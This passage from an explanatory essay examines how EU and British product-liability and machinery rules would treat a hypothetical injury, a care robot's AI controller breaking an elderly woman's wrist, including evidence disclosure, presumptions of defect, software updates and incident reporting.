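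The manufacturer must also assess the risks from a learning machine's development over its lifetime. The rule, quoted by the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions, covers hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. It does not close the responsibility gap, which concerns changes that nobody could foresee.

A certifier that does examine the robot will have little agreed guidance on AI. In July 2026 the EU moved its requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission must add them there by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no official machinery standards on AI are available yet. Until they are, machines that meet standards written for the AI Act will count as meeting the new requirements.

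This gives great influence to whoever writes the standards, and manufacturers' engineers do much of that work. They know the machines best, and a standard written without them would probably be full of mistakes. But they also benefit from tests their products can pass, and people who need lifting out of bed rarely have the time or money to sit on the committees. The earlier contact limits, for example, were set carefully but were based on the pain of healthy adults, so they overlooked the people most at risk.

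### Claiming for a broken wrist

When a robot injures someone despite being certified, liability law applies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules on liability for defective products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product. Anyone the robot hurts can claim, so a grandson or a plumber in the home has the same protection as the person who agreed to use it.

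Proving a claim has usually been the hard part, because the manufacturer knows far more about the robot than the claimant does. Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design* that once a claimant has made her case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The form matters because a judge would learn nothing from the controller's several million parameters, but might learn a lot from test results for the old and new versions. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents.

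Courts will also presume that a product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise, in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

An arm that dips halfway through a normal lift looks like an obvious malfunction, so the woman might not have to explain what went wrong inside the controller. Courts can make similar presumptions if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect was likely.

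The responsibility gap can also appear as a legal defence. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, explains that a company can escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. The manufacturer could argue that nobody knew how to predict the effect of low sun on the controller. The woman's lawyer would answer that the manufacturer could have discovered the defect by testing the robot with the curtains open.

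She may not benefit from any of this yet. Her robot was in her bedroom before the deadline, so the old rules normally apply to it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after that date, which could include retraining the whole controller, may bring an older product under the new rules. EU countries also have to write the directive into their own law, and Eversheds Sutherland reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. The Irish firm Matheson reported on 4 December, in its briefing *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that Ireland had not published a draft. Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company.

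Great Britain offers a useful contrast, because it still uses an Act of 1987 based on the EU's earlier rules. The accident comes out differently under the two systems:

| | New EU directive, once in national law | Great Britain, Act of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Must she prove carelessness? | No | No, unless she has to sue for negligence instead |
| Who must prove the defect? | She must, but a court may presume it | She must |
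| What if a software update introduced the fault? | The manufacturer stays liable if it controlled the update | The manufacturer can argue that the robot was sound when supplied |
| When does her right to claim end? | Three years after she knew enough to claim, and at most 10 years after the sale or a substantial modification, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear | Three years after she knew enough to claim, and at most 10 years after supply |

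The row about updates could decide her case. If the robot was sound when it arrived and the update made it dangerous, she might lose under the British Act and have to prove negligence. If the engineers had tested the update properly, they would not have been negligent, and she would face the full responsibility gap.

Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in October the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under British law. The commission's consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* notes that the commission has cited reports that people find it hard to win claims under the present rules. Northern Ireland must adopt the new EU rules under the post-Brexit agreement, so once it has passed the necessary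 law, the same accident could lead to a stronger claim in Belfast than in Liverpool.

### What money can't repair

Even if her claim succeeds, the woman may wait two years for her money, a long time for someone in her seventies. The money can pay for a physiotherapist, but if the wrist heals badly she may never again hold a cup with that hand. A robot company that treated €50,000 as the price of a wrist would pay what it owed and keep hurting people. Compensation is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on how often the robot may cause serious injury.

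Redress can also keep evidence from other users who need it. The manufacturer may offer her a quick settlement if she keeps the details private. She gets paid sooner and avoids a trial, but the next family learns nothing about low sun and the left arm. When Cruise left officials unaware that its taxi had dragged a woman, they found out from another agency, but no other agency could tell them about a fall in a bedroom.

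A duty to report serious injuries to a regulator, whether or not anyone claims compensation, would prevent this. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that include reporting serious incidents. But according to the Department for the Economy, these will cover only machines that use AI for safety and already fall under the rules on outside checks, and the British government expects few machines to qualify at present. If the manufacturer persuades regulators that only the hand-written monitor keeps the woman safe, its robot may not be covered.
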